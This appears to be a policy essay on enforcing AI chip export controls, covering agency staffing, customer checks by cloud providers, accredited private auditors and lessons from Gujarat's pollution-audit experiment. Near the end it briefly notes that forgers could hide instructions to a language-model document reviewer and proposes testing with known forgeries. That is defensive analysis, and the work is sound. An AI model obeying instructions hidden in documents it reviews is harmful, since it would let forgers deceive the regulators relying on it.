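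Simple metrics still need competent administration. A machine-learning expert would have prevented none of these failures, but better software could have prevented many of them by blocking staff from closing a file without a trip report and by adding companies to the watch list automatically. The same office had recommended written procedures in 2020, but the guides BIS then produced covered only data entry.

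### Staff hours for 1,000 sites

Suppose 1,000 sites each report twice a year. Of the 2,000 reports, 25% are incomplete, 30% don't match other records, and 10% need a generalist. The agency visits 100 sites at random and another 50 because something looks wrong. Each visit takes two people three eight-hour days, including travel, plus 12 hours to prepare and write it up. These figures are guesses, because no agency has run such a system.

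| Task | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks request missing information | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Clerks resolve mismatches | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Generalists review difficult reports | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Auditors visit sites | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Experts answer referred questions | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Experts recheck reports that clerks cleared | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Total | | | 14,500 |

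At 1,600 working hours per person, this comes to about nine people, plus managers, lawyers and programmers. If twice as many reports had mismatches, the agency would need roughly one more clerk. If it visited every site once a year, it would need about 41 people in all.

Sixty hours per visit would probably be a big increase for BIS. Its 11 officers abroad and two travelling agents carried out most of its 2,988 checks over the two years, which works out at about 14 hours of their time per check. That is enough to visit an office and ask to see a machine, but not to check hundreds of serial numbers.

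The Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would encourage officers to rush. The risk is real, since officers under pressure to make more visits may choose small sites close to home. But BIS already sets annual targets for these checks, so it would lose little by basing those targets on the chance of detecting a violation.

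### Checking who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies investigate their largest customers much as banks do. A cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of the customer or have substantial control over it. It would check this information against government registries, ask what the computing is for, and investigate again if the customer's use changed.

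The hardest part is confirming what the computing is for. Some cloud companies sell services designed to prevent them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, its network and the chip-hours, which the company already knows from the order.

Avellar and Grunewald would add an audit of exporters' customer checks. The exporter would screen high-risk buyers against government lists of restricted companies, and an accredited auditor or approved software service would report the results in a standard format. The agency's software would then search the shipping records for large buyers with no report. The search would catch an exporter who skipped the check, but not one who investigated a front company and found nothing wrong.

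Screening also depends on officials keeping the lists up to date. BIS's public Unverified List warns exporters about companies that it couldn't confirm were genuine. The Office of Inspector General found that 29 checks ended unverified in fiscal 2022, and none led BIS to list a company. The following year, only eight of 65 did. Listing isn't automatic, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies in 19 of these cases. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, so an exporter who searched the list wouldn't have found it.

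Banks' experience shows how much compliance depends on enforcement. American regulators didn't enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, much as an AI developer might split a project among several cloud companies.

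Most of the cost falls on the banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. That is nearly 180 times the $229 million in the 2024 federal budget for FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these duties. They expected a much lighter burden for compute because they proposed starting with customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4. The November 2026 remote-access rule applies from 759 H100s, so it affects many more customers.

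### Private auditors and laboratories

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposed that private firms make most of the visits. At the time, BIS had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Under the proposal, importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, such as an accounting firm or a testing company. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers, inspect a few closely and report any signs of diversion to BIS. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize auditors who didn't carry it out.

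Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. A simple model gives the same result. If a million chips were spread evenly across 140 sites and each of the 420 visits over six months went to a site picked at random, any one site would have about a 5% chance of never being visited. The estimate therefore seems to assume that a visit to the right site always reveals the diversion. That is reasonable if most of a cluster is gone, but an auditor who inspects only a few servers could easily miss the loss of one in a hundred.

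Aarne and Grunewald estimate that the audits would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. This works out at about $3,000 a visit, which looks too low for 60 hours of work and travel. But even at five times that, the audits would cost only 0.025% of the purchase price a year. They also estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the programme.

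The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already relies on private laboratories to certify the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to choose its own sample, so the exporter can't supply specially prepared chips. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

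The laboratory's certificate doesn't show who will use the chips. The exporter also chooses and pays the laboratory, just as importers would choose and pay their auditors. The rule doesn't require a second laboratory to repeat any of the tests.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced a similar system for industrial pollution in 1996. Plants hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost.

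Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for it. The exact number was 233, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the research. These plants had to follow new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
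- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced return visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, often by a small margin. Auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false report under the new system. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors.

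Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is fairly small compared with the normal variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the standard.

Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants in the new system got them all at once. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. An agency that adopted only random assignment might see a much smaller improvement.

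### Random visits or an inspector's judgement

The same four economists also studied how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. Using a model, the economists estimated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

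Choosing inspection targets at random gives a known chance of detection, and nobody can bribe an official to influence the choice. But experienced inspectors often know where to look. The Office of Inspector General wants BIS to define a method for choosing targets. Written guidance would help new specialists, but a rigid formula could stop the best ones from using what they know.

An agency can measure how much its specialists' knowledge helps by making both random visits and visits the specialists choose. BIS says that almost 20% of its Russia and Belarus checks ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which it takes as evidence that the checks work. Without random visits for comparison, BIS can't know whether its specialists choose better than chance. The staffing estimate above allows for 100 random visits and 50 chosen ones, so an agency could compare their results every year and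 adjust the mix.

### What carries over to data centres

The findings about payment probably apply to data centres too. An agency could charge owners a fee per chip, pay auditors from the proceeds and decide which auditor goes where. Back-checks should be more informative than they were in Gujarat, because serial numbers, unlike emissions, don't change from day to day. If a second auditor finds 60 servers missing a week after the first visit, the owner should have a removal record for each one.

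Bribery is a bigger danger because chips are valuable. With a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who cares only about money will accept a bribe unless they would lose more than five times its value if caught. A smuggler with dozens of servers, each worth about $240,000, could easily offer $100,000, so the auditor would need more than $500,000 at stake. A global firm would lose far more than that if it lost its accreditation. A local firm that makes 50 visits a year at $3,000 each has revenue of only $150,000, so the agency might require a large deposit from it or check its work more often.

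Random assignment also requires enough auditors. In Gujarat, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, so 473 plants needed at least 32 teams. If only four or five firms can audit a server hall, the same firms will keep returning to each owner, and some may also want to sell that owner consulting services.

The agency's own staff could do the back-checks. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than the others.

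Gujarat's regulator had a major advantage over BIS because it could close a plant or disconnect its water and electricity. BIS can't shut down a building in Malaysia. It can fine the owner or block future chip sales, but a smuggler who doesn't expect to buy more chips may not care. More truthful audits might therefore reduce smuggling less than they reduced pollution in Gujarat.

### Confidential records, small operators and AI review

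An auditor who sees only the owner's papers can't discover a delivery that the owner left out. BIS's confidential export filings might reveal it, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving accredited auditors secure access to them. BIS could disclose less by comparing the records itself and sending the auditor a list of serial numbers to find. Customer lists are also sensitive, since an auditor may work for competing cloud companies. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may also limit how far those companies can warn one another about a suspicious customer.

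Visits cost small operators much more relative to the value of their chips. If an H100 costs $30,000, a $6,000 visit adds 0.002% to the cost of 10,000 chips, but 1.25% to the cost of a university's 16 chips. An agency could ask small sites for a one-page return and visit one in fifty each year.

Officials may also underestimate the paperwork. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that submitting a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. Yet applicants must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

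Avellar and Grunewald think large language models could do much of the document review. BIS's manual searches are so slow that even an imperfect tool could be a big improvement. Language models are good at messy tasks, such as finding the buyer's name on a scanned waybill. Ordinary software should then match the names and serial numbers, because it gives the same answer every time and officials can explain the result in court.

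A forger could test fake documents on similar models until the fakes pass, or hide instructions to the model in the text. The agency should therefore mix known forgeries in with the real files and record how many the system misses. If the agency buys the model from an AI developer, it should avoid using that model to review the developer's own reports.

### The experts an agency can't do without

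The staffing estimate includes only 1,600 hours of expert work, enough for one person. But few people know chip design, data-centre networks and model training equally well, and the agency would have no one to do this work if its only expert left. Four or five experts is probably a sensible minimum. The Bureau of Industry and Security already has some of this expertise, and in the November 2026 rule it directs technical questions to the head of its AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division.

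Regulators also need experts for work that no individual report would prompt. Experts have to set the default utilization, keep the table of chips' TPP up to date and write the questions that auditors ask. They should also recheck a random sample of the reports that clerks have cleared, because clerks can't refer problems they don't recognize. If 5% of cleared reports contained something only an expert would notice, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

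The hardest problem to notice is a number that is still accurate but no longer useful. Suppose developers learn to train leading models across many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Every site could report honestly and stay below the threshold, and the clerks would see nothing wrong. Recognizing that the threshold no longer identified the models the agency was concerned about would take experts who read the research and talk to engineers.

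An annual test would make it easier to spot when the compute threshold no longer works. Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could list the year's most capable models, and the agency could count how many its threshold had identified before release. A fall from nine in ten to six in ten would be a strong reason to revise the rule. The experts should publish the result themselves, because managers who have built an inspection system around the threshold may be reluctant to admit that it is failing.
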